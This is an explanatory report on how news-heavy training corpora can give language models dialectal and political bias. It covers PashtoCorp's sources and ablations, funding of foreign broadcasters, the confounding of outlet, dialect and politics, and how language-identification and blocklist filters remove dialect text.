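# Dialectal and Political Bias in Language Models Trained on News-Heavy Web Text

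## Background on news corpora, dialects and political slant

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Chatbots, translation tools and many content-moderation systems use these models, which learn a language mostly from the text that developers train them on. News organisations wrote much of that text, especially in languages with little else online. Journalists mostly write in a standard variety, the form of a language that schools and governments use, and every outlet has an owner and an editorial line. A model trained on their work might therefore handle one form of the language better than others, or lean towards one side in politics. Researchers call both of these "bias", a word they also use for several other things.

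A corpus is a collection of texts, and it is news-heavy when news articles make up its largest or deciding share. A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data, however many people speak it. Pashto has about 60 million speakers, yet Rahman (2026), in *PashtoCorp*, puts the whole Pashto Wikipedia at roughly 6 million words. A dialect is a regional or social variety of a language, and the term carries no judgement of its worth. The standard variety is partly an ideal. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), following the linguist Rosina Lippi-Green, treats it as a form that is modelled on writing and that no real community speaks. Yang (2026) points out in *The Dialect Tax* that governments and schools favour standard dialects, which gives speakers of those dialects opportunities that others lack.

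### How a model learns from text

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, compare it to a guessing game. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. For example, after "so long and thanks for", it might assign 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". The training program then checks which word actually came next and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make that word slightly more probable in that context. It repeats this step one word at a time, over billions or trillions of words.

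Language models learn to predict their training text, and nobody has to label that text because it already contains the correct answers. This also means that any spelling, grammar or phrasing in the text counts as correct. If nine texts in ten are newspaper prose, training mostly rewards the model for predicting newspaper prose.

Models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens and is also fitted to a training corpus. It tends to keep common spellings whole and split rarer ones. In Yang's example, "building" may be a single token, while "buildin'" may become three.

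A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers add post-training. Jurafsky and Martin divide this into three steps. In instruction tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with good responses. In preference alignment, it trains on pairs of responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Lastly, developers reward it for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. The people who write the examples and pick the better responses have their own preferences about politics and good writing, and the model can learn these regardless of what news it was pretrained on.

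Many teams cannot afford to pretrain a model from scratch, so they take an existing one and continue the same word-prediction training on a corpus of their choice, a method called continued pretraining. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* describes this as training as if the new data came at the end of the old. In *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) applied this method to the archive of a Swedish publisher, Bonnier News, whose articles run from 1991 to 2026. A model trained only on Swedish journalism for long enough may lose other abilities, a known problem called forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix in some text like the model's earlier training data. In most of their mixtures, Borggren and colleagues added computer code, English or general Swedish text, each at a tenth of the total.

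People generally use language models through downstream systems, such as chatbots, classifiers that flag abusive posts, and tools that pick out names in articles. Some of these systems are built on a post-trained model. Others, including many classifiers for smaller languages, are built directly on a pretrained model with a little extra training on labelled examples.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. For a text of n words, Jurafsky and Martin define it as the inverse of the probability the model gives the whole text, with an nth root to cancel the effect of length:

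perplexity(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁ … wₙ)^(−1/n)

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If a model gives the three words in "They will leave" probabilities of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/16, the product is 1/512. The inverse of that is 512, and the cube root of 512 is 8. This means the model's average uncertainty per word was equal to that of a choice among eight equally likely words.

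Now take "They finna leave". In African American English "finna" marks the immediate future, and it hardly ever appears in newspapers. Suppose the model gives "finna" a probability of 1/256 and treats the other two words as before. The product falls to 1/32,768 and the perplexity rises to 32. One unfamiliar word has quadrupled the score of a sentence that means nearly the same thing. (All of these probabilities are invented.)

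Perplexity has limits as a way to compare language varieties. Scores from two models are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary, and a test text that was also in the training data will have a misleadingly low score. Some models predict hidden words from the words on both sides, and their perplexities are on a different scale. A better score also does not guarantee better performance on a real task. High perplexity on a dialect is a sign that the model predicts its text poorly, but it does not show that the model will misunderstand the dialect, let alone treat its speakers unfairly.

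### Where the text comes from

Most openly documented models draw mainly on Common Crawl, a nonprofit that uses software to collect web pages and publishes copies of them. According to Common Crawl, its August 2026 crawl held 2.14 billion pages. In *News Dataset Available* (2016), the organisation said it started a separate news crawl, with daily releases, because monthly snapshots suit encyclopedias better than breaking stories. In a mailing-list post of the same title, Nagel (2016) counted over 1,000 news sites and 50,000 articles a day at the launch. The crawler found articles mostly through RSS feeds, the machine-readable lists of new articles that many sites publish. Outlets that had no feed, or were missing from the directory the feeds came from, were less likely to be included.

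The third method is to scrape chosen sites one at a time. For each site, a programmer specifies a starting address, which links to follow, and where the article text is on the page. Rahman needed 10 to 20 lines of configuration for a typical Pashto site. Teams also combine methods. For example, the South African corpus in *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) draws on WURA, an African-language collection that adds targeted crawls of local news sites to cleaned-up web text.

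Publishers can ask crawlers not to collect their sites, and Common Crawl keeps a public register of the legal opt-out requests it receives. If commercial newspapers opt out and state broadcasters do not, the political make-up of the next corpus changes even though no developer chose to change it.

### Why corpus builders turn to news

News is often the only large body of text in a smaller language. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) describes a dataset of names in African languages whose compilers chose news partly because it existed in many of the languages they wanted. For Shona and Swahili, they took text from Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster.

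News is also edited, so it tends to have consistent spelling and few fragments of other languages, while open web crawls for the same languages can be full of machine-made or mislabelled pages. In *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind*, Doddapaneni, Aralikatte and colleagues (2022) wanted a "clean and diverse corpus" and made news the primary source of IndicCorp v2, a collection for the languages of India. These two aims can conflict, because the editing that makes an article clean may also remove the regional spellings and spoken forms that would have made the corpus diverse in dialect.

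News articles are also dated, which let Borggren and colleagues draw most of their test articles from 2022 onwards to lower the chance that the original model had already seen them. News sites are easy to scrape because a site builds thousands of articles on one page template and often keeps them in a single archive. International broadcasters sort their output by language, so a scraper can collect only Pashto articles by keeping to addresses that contain the Pashto section's code.

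### Three things called dialect bias

The first is rarity, meaning that a variety makes up a small share of the corpus. One can establish this from the data without running a model, but only if there is some way to recognise the variety in writing. This is a serious limitation for dialects that people mostly speak.

The second is a performance gap, where the model does worse on text in the variety. It might answer fewer questions correctly, or fail to recognise the text as belonging to the language. Testing for this gap requires the same content in both varieties, because dialect texts from social media may be harder than newspaper sentences for reasons unrelated to dialect. Yang uses parallel texts that differ only in wording, not in meaning.

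The third is prejudice, where the model rates speakers of a variety lower, for instance as less employable, when only the form of their language differs. This can happen even when the model understands every word. The literature does not always distinguish prejudice from performance. The survey *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (2024) discusses errors in language identification and prejudiced predictions of employability or criminality under one heading, fair technology. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), which concerns dialect and housing discrimination, distinguishes more sharply between a shortage of data and covert prejudice.

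The distinction between a dialect's rarity and prejudice against it matters because the remedies differ. Adding text in the dialect makes it less rare and may well narrow a performance gap. But it could leave prejudice unchanged, or make it worse, if the added text mainly shows criminals and comic characters speaking the dialect.

### Three things called political bias

Slant here means a systematic lean of a text or model towards one political side, government or party. A stance is support for or opposition to one stated policy or actor. A model can take a stance on rent control without having a slant, which requires many stances that favour the same side.

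Skewed data is political slant in the corpus, and it is hard to measure because the result depends on the baseline. The baseline could be the electorate, the country's press as a whole, or an even split between parties, and the same corpus can lean in opposite directions depending on which is used. News also contains a lot of reported speech, which makes slant harder to detect. An article that quotes a minister at length may endorse the minister, attack the minister or do neither, and counting names or phrases will not distinguish these cases.

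Skewed answers are slanted responses to political questions. Jurafsky and Martin write that training data comes disproportionately from authors in the US and other developed countries, "which skews the resulting generation" towards their perspectives and topics. The January 2026 draft of *Large Language Models* has "likely skews", which is better because a model trained on both government and opposition papers can continue an article in either voice, depending on how the article begins. When a question gives no such cue, the proportions in the corpus do not settle what the model will write.

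Unequal errors occur in a downstream system, such as a content filter. A filter might wrongly remove 10 of every 100 harmless posts, a rate its makers find tolerable. If government supporters and the opposition post equally often, that average could combine 4 wrongful removals per 100 for supporters with 16 for the opposition. The filter's output contains no opinions, and asking the underlying model for its views on taxation would not reveal this difference.

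### The causal chain

The worry about news comes down to a chain of causes:

outlets → corpus → filters → pretraining → post-training → downstream system

An outlet's initial weight in a crawled corpus depends on how much text it publishes and how easily a crawler can reach it, and hardly at all on how many people read it. A state news agency that publishes hundreds of items a day will outweigh a respected weekly.

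Filters then change the proportions. Developers commonly score documents for quality, often by their resemblance to reference texts such as Wikipedia and books, which could favour the standard variety over speech-like writing. Removing duplicates may reduce the share of text from newspaper groups, whose titles often run the same article. Borggren and colleagues kept only the longest version of each article, so a story that a chain printed in twenty titles would count once.

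These proportions need not carry over in any simple way into the model's tendencies during pretraining, for the reason given above. Post-training can then weaken, hide or reverse a tendency, or add one that was absent from the news text. A chatbot's slant is therefore weak evidence about the news it was trained on. A classifier built directly on a pretrained model skips most of post-training, though its labelled examples reflect the judgements of whoever labelled them. A chatbot that searches the web before answering can also pick up an outlet's slant from the search results, even if its training data did not contain it.

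Each kind of evidence covers only part of the link between training data and model behavior. A source audit describes only the data, by counting who published the documents in a corpus and where, and tests of a finished model measure only its behavior. A correlation connects the two, but something else may have produced both. The most direct test is to train the same model twice on different news and compare the results, or to retrain it without one part of the data, which researchers call an ablation. This is expensive, and only people with access to the training data can do it. As Jurafsky and Martin note, the training details of the large commercial models are not public, so outsiders can test the models but cannot check which newspapers they were trained on.

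## Who wrote the text in news-heavy corpora

A source audit begins with a list of the websites and datasets in a corpus. People who build corpora for smaller languages often publish such a list. PashtoCorp, which Rahman released in March 2026, is a useful example because it comes with a source table, an ablation and a statement about dialect.

### How Rahman assembled PashtoCorp

PashtoCorp contains 1.25 billion words in 2.81 million documents from 39 sources. Seven are existing datasets, such as FineWeb2, HPLT and CulturaX, which other teams made mostly from general web crawls. Researchers have found state-scripted Chinese news in CulturaX. Rahman used purpose-built scrapers to collect text from the other 32 sources, which are mostly Pashto news sites and radio services.

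Every document then went through three filters. The language filter discarded any document in which fewer than 70% of the tokens were in Pashto script. In practice this tests for Arabic script in general, so a page in Dari or Urdu could also pass. The duplicate filter computed a short code, called a hash, from each document's text and dropped any document whose hash had already appeared. The last filter removed documents of fewer than 10 words. Together the filters removed 1.48 million of 4.29 million documents, or 35%. Rahman's table gives 25.5%, which does not match the counts beside it.

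The duplicate filter removes only copies that are identical apart from capitals and spacing. If FineWeb2 holds a BBC article with a photo caption that Rahman's scraper left out, the two versions have different hashes and both stay in the corpus. The web-crawl datasets may therefore contain many articles from the outlets that Rahman scraped directly, and the source table would not show this.

The shares and averages below follow from Rahman's counts.

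| Category | Documents | Share of documents | Share of words | Words per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl datasets | 1,447,599 | 51.5% | 61.9% | 534 |
| News radio | 1,000,213 | 35.6% | 17.8% | 223 |
| Afghan news sites | 158,644 | 5.6% | 6.2% | 491 |
| Aggregators and blogs | 164,808 | 5.9% | 6.0% | 452 |
| PDF books and reports | 16,867 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 4,838 |
| Encyclopedia | 19,523 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 697 |
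| Translations and other | 3,259 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1,964 |

### How much of it is news

Four foreign broadcasters supplied about 1.01 million documents, or 36% of the corpus. Radio Azadi supplied 720,871 of them, Voice of America (VOA) 205,284, BBC Pashto 51,736 and Deutsche Welle 33,027. Their total is slightly larger than that of the news radio category. Rahman may have put one of the broadcasters in a different category, or counted the outlets and the categories at different stages of processing.

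Radio items are short, however, so the news radio category makes up only 18% of the words. The share of words is usually the better guide to a category's effect on training, because a model learns from each token and long documents contain more tokens. The share of documents better indicates how many separate stories came from one newsroom. An audit that reports only the share of documents can make the same broadcasters look twice as important as an audit that reports only the share of words.

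Rahman summarises the corpus as 87.8% "news and web crawl". Crawled pages can include shops, sermons and forums as well as newspapers, so this figure is not the share of news. It is also hard to reproduce, since web crawl and news radio together make up 87.1% of documents, and adding the Afghan news sites brings the total to 92.7%.

Text from the radio services and the Afghan sites, which is certainly news, makes up 41% of documents and 24% of words. If every page in the web-crawl datasets were also news, the share of words would rise to 86%. The true share of words is between 24% and 86%, and the source table isn't enough to narrow that range. Counting the web addresses of the crawled pages could narrow it, if the datasets kept them.

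### Who funds the broadcasters

The US government funds the two largest of the four, Radio Azadi and VOA, which together supplied 926,155 documents, a third of PashtoCorp. Radio Azadi is the Afghan service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL). VOA belongs to the US Agency for Global Media (USAGM), whose press release *VOA officially launches Afghan satellite TV channel* describes VOA as government-funded but independent. The other two, the BBC and Deutsche Welle, are British and German public broadcasters.

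An outlet's funding does not prove that its reporting is slanted. According to *RFE/RL Condemns Cutoff Of Its Broadcasts In 13 Afghan Cities*, a Taliban official accused the US-funded outlets of "one-sided broadcasts", while RFE/RL said that it covers stories the state media suppress, such as the treatment of women and girls. A count of documents cannot settle that dispute, but it does show that much of the corpus's reporting on Afghan politics comes from newsrooms abroad, which the country's current rulers oppose. In a survey that USAGM commissioned, half of the Afghan adults questioned said they used Radio Azadi, one of these newsrooms, every week.

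In March 2025 the US government cut back both organisations. VOA's Dari and Pashto services stopped publishing online on 15 and 16 March, while Radio Azadi kept its website and live programmes going in both languages, according to the Centre for Information Resilience's *US-funded local language media at risk of closure*. In January 2026 Congress refused to end USAGM's funding and approved $653 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). VOA later resumed work in a few languages, and Small Wars Journal listed six of them, including Pashto. By October 2026 VOA was broadcasting in eight languages, down from 49 before the cuts, according to *Timeline of the VOA shutdown* by #SaveVOA, a campaign for the broadcaster.

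Radio Azadi was also still publishing in Pashto in 2026, when it reported in *د افغانستان ښځو ته د «چاټم هوس» ۲۰۲۶ کال جایزه ورکړل شوه* that the women of Afghanistan had been awarded that year's Chatham House Prize. The Taliban have taken the station off AM and FM radio, but RFE/RL has continued its broadcasts by other means. In October 2026 the Taliban also suspended the BBC's FM broadcasts in Pashto, Dari and English, which the Committee to Protect Journalists condemned in *Taliban suspends BBC Dari, Pashto, and English FM broadcasts across Afghanistan* (2026). Rahmati (2026) reported in *BBC FM Radio Broadcasts Suspended Across Afghanistan* that the BBC's programmes remained available on other platforms. The loss of FM matters little for corpus builders, because scrapers collect text from websites.

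Because of the cuts to VOA, a Pashto corpus built in 2028 will have a gap in its VOA text, and the articles before and after the gap may differ. Journalists suing USAGM argue that the administration has restricted VOA's reporting based on viewpoint, and the government has asked the court to dismiss the case. If the journalists are right, articles labeled "VOA" follow two editorial lines. An audit therefore needs article dates as well as outlet names.

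### What each source contributed to a model

Rahman tested the sources by leaving out one group at a time. The first test was a count of the distinct words that disappeared from the corpus. For the second, Rahman continued pretraining XLM-R, a multilingual model that predicts hidden words, on the remaining text. Rahman then scored each resulting model on perplexity and on named-entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text.

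The score for names is called F1. It combines precision (P), the share of the system's answers that are right, with recall (R), the share of the real names that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, if a system finds 20% of the names and half of what it marks is correct, its F1 is about 29%.

| Group removed | Distinct words lost | Perplexity | F1 on names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (750 training steps) | none | 6.06 | 19.6% |
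| Web crawl | 30.1% | 6.58 | 18.9% |
| Wikipedia | 1.3% | 6.41 | 10.3% |
| SWN, a small source | 0.1% | 6.40 | 13.6% |
| PDF books | 35.1% | 6.38 | 12.9% |
| Afghan news | 3.0% | 6.31 | 21.5% |
| News radio | 0.9% | 6.20 | 13.0% |

PDF books make up 0.6% of the documents but contain 2.2 million distinct words that occur nowhere else, whereas the news radio group, with over a million documents, has only 55,234 such words. Rahman concludes that broadcast language is repetitive, which is plausible, but the gap has two other possible explanations. Text extracted from PDFs often contains broken or joined words, each of which would count as a new word. The web-crawl datasets may also contain the broadcasters' articles, in which case few words would be unique to the news radio group, however varied its language was.

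The perplexity results are harder to interpret. Rahman writes that removing news radio "slightly *improves*" perplexity, to 6.20, but the model trained on the full corpus scored better, at 6.06. That comparison is also unfair, because the full-corpus model trained for 750 steps and the others for only 400. The experiment did not include a model trained on the full corpus for 400 steps.

The run without SWN can roughly stand in for a run on the full corpus, since SWN accounts for only 0.4% of the documents. That model had a perplexity of 6.40 and an F1 score for names of 13.6%. If all the models were tested on the same text, removing news radio may have improved perplexity from about 6.40 to 6.20. Rahman reports that removing Wikipedia lowered the F1 score by 47%, but the drop is closer to a quarter when measured against the run without SWN. By the same comparison, the apparent harm from removing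 news radio almost disappears, with an F1 score of 13.0% against 13.6%.

Even these differences may be noise. Each score for names in the ablation comes from one training run with a single random seed, and the system learned the task from only 100 labelled sentences. Elsewhere in the paper, the original XLM-R model averages 19.0% on this task over five seeds, 13.0% over three seeds in a second experiment, and 43.4% over five seeds in a third that also used 100 sentences. These averages differ by up to 30 points, a wider gap than any in the ablation. In the third experiment, the original model also beat the one with extra Pashto training, which scored 39.4%, although Rahman's headline result is that the extra training raised the score from 19.0% to 21.0%.

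Each training run used at most 100 million words, or 8% of the corpus. Rahman therefore treats the gains as lower bounds, but more training could also change which sources matter most. The ablation measured how well models predict text and find names. Rahman did not test how removing the broadcasters would affect a model's political answers or its handling of dialect.

### Why the extra training did not help with social media

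Rahman also tested whether PashtoCorp helped a model recognise offensive language in social media posts, and found that it did not. With 34,400 labelled posts, 80% of them for training, the original XLM-R had a macro-F1 score of 94.1% and the version with extra Pashto training had 94.0%. Macro-F1 averages the F1 of each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Rahman attributes this to the difference between news and casual writing. PashtoCorp contains 91.6% of the distinct words in the posts and 95.9% of those in the test for names. The 3,651 missing words include colloquialisms, informal verb forms and variant spellings. If this explanation is right, it matters for dialect too, because people are more likely to use regional forms in a casual post than in a news report.

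However, the model already scored 94% after training on about 27,500 labelled posts, so more pretraining of any kind may not have helped. The result is therefore only weak evidence that news text prepares a model poorly for informal language. Repeating the test after pretraining on an equal amount of social media text, or with only a few hundred labelled posts, could separate the two explanations.

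### A dialect claim without a count

Rahman writes that Kandahari and Yousafzai Pashto are over-represented in the corpus, while Pakistani Pashto, including the Peshawar and Waziri dialects, is under-represented. The paper contains no count of dialects. This may be an inference from geography, since most of the outlets are based in Afghanistan or serve it. The claim is also puzzling because Yousafzai Pashto is spoken mainly in Pakistan, in and around the Peshawar valley.

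"Over-represented" is a comparison between two shares:

representation = share of the corpus in a dialect / share of speakers who use it

A dialect with 30% of the speakers and 45% of the words would score 1.5. Rahman gives neither number for any dialect.

The easiest way to estimate how much of a corpus is written in each regional variety is to record where each outlet is based and assign its text to the local variety. This might work for a small-town newspaper, but it works badly for international broadcasters, which have head offices in cities such as Prague, Washington and London and may employ staff from several regions. An editor may also have changed a reporter's regional wording to suit the house style.

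Another method is to count marker words, meaning words or spellings that only one variety uses. In French, *septante* for seventy points to Belgium or Switzerland, because people in France say *soixante-dix*. Pashto spelling doesn't show one of the best-known dialect differences. The letter ښ sounds roughly like "sh" in Kandahar and "kh" in Peshawar, which is why English has both "Pashto" and "Pakhto" for the language, but newspapers in both cities print the same letter. An auditor would have to find differences in vocabulary or grammar that do appear in print, and these may be rare in any one article.

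A dialect classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to combine many such clues and predict the variety of a new text. Its errors can distort the estimated share of each variety in a corpus. Suppose that 80% of a corpus is Kandahari, and that the classifier recognises 70% of Kandahari texts but also labels 30% of the others as Kandahari. The estimated Kandahari share will be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. An auditor who knows both error rates can calculate the true share from this estimate, but only if the rates were measured on texts like those in the corpus.

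### Why edited news is hard to classify by region

Classifying French news by country is still difficult, even though French has far more text and better tools than Pashto. For *FreCDo*, Găman, Domingues and colleagues (2022) collected 413,522 three-sentence passages from news sites in Belgium, Canada, France and Switzerland. They labelled each passage by its source website, without checking who had written it.

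A program can do well on such labels without learning anything about dialect. If all the Swiss training text comes from one newspaper, the program can learn that paper's punctuation, common phrases or usual subjects. To guard against this, Găman and colleagues used different outlets within each country for training, validation (checking progress during development) and final testing. They searched for articles on war and Ukraine for training, and on global warming and Covid for the final test. They replaced the names of people and places with a placeholder.

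Their best classifier, built on the French language model CamemBERT, identified the right country for 55.8% of the test passages, compared with 41.5% for always guessing the most common country. Its macro-F1 was 39.67%, partly because it did worst on Canadian French, which had the fewest passages in every part of the data. The same classifier had reached 73.5% accuracy on the validation outlets, which were also unfamiliar to it, so accuracy on one set of unfamiliar newspapers did not reliably predict accuracy on another.

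Găman and colleagues say that written texts are harder to identify than speech because professional writing is more standardised. Some of the clues were clearly regional, such as *septante* and *nonante* (seventy and ninety), or a Swiss text's use of *paraphe* where a writer in France would write *signature*. But the word *francs* also helped to identify Swiss passages. It shows which currency an article is about, and a Parisian reporter writing about Swiss banks would use it too.

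A Pashto classifier trained on dialect labels assigned by outlet would have the same weakness. It might label nearly every Radio Azadi article with the dialect its developers had assigned to that outlet, and its dialect counts would then be counts of outlets. To avoid this, speakers of the different varieties would need to label a sample of articles without knowing where they were published. They might also need a "cannot tell" option, which could be the most common answer for edited news.

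### Corpora with other mixtures of sources

IndicCorp v2, a collection of text in Indian languages drawn mainly from news, is much larger than PashtoCorp. Doddapaneni and colleagues gathered 20.9 billion tokens in 24 languages. Hindi and Indian English account for 60% of these, while Kashmiri has only about 60,000. To find websites, the team searched for each language's most frequent words. People then visited the sites to check that they were genuine and contained clean text in the right language. They rejected between 1% and 33% of the addresses, depending on the language. The team also added text from Wikipedia and from OSCAR, a web-crawl collection.

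This is more human checking than most web corpora receive, but it is not a source audit, since a site can be genuine, clean and in the right language and still belong to a political party. The main size table lists tokens by language and not by outlet, so readers cannot tell from it whether, for example, one newspaper group dominates Assamese. Searching for frequent words could also favour sites in the standard variety, because the most frequent words in existing text mostly have standard spellings.

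The text in the Kurdish corpus Pewan comes from only two publishers. Esmaili and Salavati (2013), in *Sorani Kurdish versus Kurmanji Kurdish*, chose Peyamner, a news agency in Iraqi Kurdistan, and VOA because both had many articles on varied subjects and were easy to crawl. The corpus covers the two main dialects of Kurdish. Sorani uses an Arabic-based alphabet and Kurmanji a Latin-based one, so a simple program can tell them apart by their letters, which let the researchers count the articles in each.

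The corpus contains 18.1 million words of Sorani and 4.1 million of Kurmanji, although Kurmanji has more speakers. Esmaili and Salavati attribute the shortage of Kurmanji text online partly to decades of severe restrictions on Kurdish in Turkey, where most Kurmanji speakers live. The imbalance therefore has a political cause unrelated to either agency's editorial line. News vocabulary was also so common in the corpus that Esmaili and Salavati had to remove "Iraq", "Government" and "Reported" from the most frequent words by hand when they compiled a list of common function words.

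The Balochistan Educational and Cultural Organization's *NAWA-E-WATAN Balochi Newspaper Corpus* (2026) contains about 1.02 million tokens from a single newspaper, Nawa-e-Watan, including political news and editorials. The text is in Western Balochi, also called Rakhshani, which the organisation describes as the variety most common in print. Because all the text is in one file, a developer who wanted the news reports without the editorials would have to separate them by reading or by building a classifier.

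Web corpora for small languages do not always depend on news. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (Arabov and Khaybullina, 2026) uses the Bashkir Web Corpus to adapt models to Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. Wikipedia supplies 59% of the corpus's 71,567 documents, while the largest news source, azatliq.org, supplies 10.5%. Arabov and Khaybullina warn that so much encyclopedia text shifts the corpus towards a formal style. Replacing news with Wikipedia may therefore reduce dependence on any one newsroom without adding much everyday or regional language.

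The news share also grew when the researchers made a dataset for a classifier that separates news from analysis. They drew only on the news sources, and azatliq.org's share rose to 28%. That site belongs to Radio Azatliq, which RFE/RL lists among its services for Russia. An audit of the main corpus would understate how much this US-funded outlet contributed to the classifier's dataset.

### When outlet, dialect and politics coincide

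A model trained on one newspaper learns that paper's language and its politics from the same sentences. If the model later favours a dialect or a party, it can be hard to tell whether it is responding to the language or the politics. Researchers call this a confound, meaning two possible causes always occur together.

Take an invented country with two newspapers. One supports the government and writes in the northern dialect, and the other supports the opposition and writes in the southern dialect. A researcher asks a model to rate the trustworthiness of articles from both, and describes each rating like this:

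rating = a + b × D + c × G + error

D is 1 for a northern article and 0 for a southern one. G is 1 for a pro-government article and 0 for an opposition one. The researcher wants to know b, the effect of dialect, and c, the effect of politics. But in this country D and G are the same for every article, so the equation reduces to:

rating = a + (b + c) × D + error

The data can determine only the sum of b and c. Suppose northern articles score 10 points higher. The whole difference could be due to dialect or to politics, or dialect could add 30 points while politics takes away 20. Collecting another million articles from the same two newspapers would not separate the two effects.

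A developer worried about US influence in PashtoCorp might remove Radio Azadi and retrain. This would also remove a quarter of the documents, along with the regional habits of the station's writers and editors. If the new model handled Kandahari Pashto differently or gave different answers about the Taliban, the developer could not attribute either change to the station's politics alone. The problem is more extreme in the Balochi corpus, which has one newspaper and one variety, so sources and varieties cannot be compared within it.

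To separate the two causes, researchers need articles that break the pattern, such as opposition articles in the northern dialect. Pewan comes closer to this than the other corpora, because both of its agencies publish in both dialects:

| Articles | Sorani | Kurmanji |
|---|---|---|
| Peyamner | 96,920 | 19,873 |
| VOA | 18,420 | 5,699 |

A researcher could compare only the Sorani articles from Peyamner and VOA, so that the choice between Sorani and Kurmanji would not explain any difference between the agencies. Comparing Peyamner's Sorani articles with its Kurmanji ones would hold the agency constant. However, an agency may cover different subjects for readers in Iraq and in Turkey, and the two alphabets make a model's scores on the two dialects hard to compare. The agencies could also use different dialects within Sorani, which the alphabet would not reveal.

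## What quality filters and language identification remove

Corpus builders discard most of the web text they collect, and their filters can change the balance of dialects and outlets before training begins. A source audit of the finished corpus cannot show this change because it covers only the pages that were kept. Researchers measure what a filter removes by running it on text of known origin or by comparing a corpus before and after filtering.

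### From raw crawl to corpus

FineWeb is an English corpus of 15 trillion tokens that the company Hugging Face made from Common Crawl. *GneissWeb* (2025) lists the main steps:

1. A program extracts the text from each web page.
2. A blocklist of web addresses removes adult sites.
3. A language identifier scores each page, and only pages that score at least 0.65 for English stay in.
4. Rules remove pages with too much repetition or other signs of junk.
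5. A duplicate filter drops near-copies within each crawl.
6. Further rules, taken from an older corpus called C4, remove more low-quality pages.

Hugging Face also published a stricter version, FineWeb-Edu, which adds a classifier that scores how educational each page is. It keeps 1.3 trillion tokens.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared five filters in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* by applying each separately to the same sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl.

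| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| Common words (at least two uses of words such as "the" and "of") | 50.4% |
| Repetition | 45.3% |
| English identification | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (the three above and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, duplicate removal and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

Most of this loss has nothing to do with dialect. Much of the web is not in English, and many pages consist of privacy notices, computer code or spam. A filter changes the make-up of a corpus only if it keeps some kinds of text at a higher rate than others:

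new share = old share × (rate of keeping this kind of text / rate of keeping all text)

If a dialect makes up 2% of the pages and a filter keeps 10% of all pages but only 5% of the dialect's, the dialect's share falls to 1%.

### Why language identifiers lose dialects

A language identifier is a classifier that guesses the language of a text, usually from short sequences of letters, and gives a confidence score. It can choose only among the labels its developers gave it. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, point out that if a language has no label, a corpus builder will either lose text in that language or file it under another. For their corpus, which extends FineWeb to more than 1,000 languages, they chose an identifier with 1,880 labels over one with 176. Even 1,880 labels cover at most about a quarter of the world's 7,000 languages, and a far smaller share of their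 dialects.

About 40,000 people in Switzerland speak Romansh, which has several varieties. According to *Robust Language Identification for Romansh Varieties* (2026), existing identifiers either ignore Romansh or treat it as a single language. A purpose-built classifier distinguished six varieties with 97% accuracy on text similar to its training data. The varieties therefore differ enough in writing for a program to tell them apart, but the existing identifiers lacked labels for them.

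Closely related languages cause a second problem. *CHALIS* (2026) gives the example "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak. An identifier trained on nine Czech texts for every Slovak one should label this sentence Czech with 90% confidence, so most mistakes will favour the larger language. Dialects are in a similar position because the standard variety usually supplies far more of the training text.

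Language identifiers often confuse closely related varieties. *What Language is This?* (2026) reports that a new method raised macro-F1 from 0.53 to 0.72 on DSL-ML 2024, a test of such varieties, but many errors remain. *KréyoLID* (2025), a paper on French-based Creoles, reports that filtering Common Crawl has produced only modest results for Arabic and Hindi in Latin letters, although millions of people write them this way.

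Dialect text with the right label can still fail the confidence test. For each language, Penedo and colleagues set the cutoff like this:

cutoff = max(0.3, min(0.9, median score − standard deviation))

Suppose a language's pages have a median score of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.15, which gives a cutoff of 0.80. If 5% of the pages are in a dialect and score about 0.7, they hardly affect the median, and the filter removes nearly all of them. (These scores are invented.)

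The best Swahili model came from a cutoff of about 0.3, which removed almost 65% of the documents labelled as Swahili. Much of the removed text was probably noise or in other languages, since the model did better without it. Benchmark scores do not measure how much of it was regional or informal Swahili. PashtoCorp's filter checked only the script, so it would not have removed a Pashto dialect in this way.

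Language identification can remove pages written in English. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) took pages from 10.3 million websites and used each site's description of itself to infer where it came from. They then simulated removing the pages with the lowest scores for English. One identifier, CLD2, removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Some of these pages were in English but contained many local names, while others also contained text in a second language.

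### A word list that removed African American English

C4 is an English corpus made from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), an early audit, found that its largest source was Google's patent site. Wikipedia and news sites such as the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times and Al Jazeera were also among the 25 largest sources.

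C4's blocklist filter removed every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. The list included "sex", so the filter also removed pages about medicine and law. When Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of the removed pages by subject, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. The filter removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, probably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word.

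Dodge and colleagues measured the blocklist's effect on dialect using a classifier trained on 60 million tweets, which were matched by location to US census data on race and ethnicity. According to the classifier's labels, the blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

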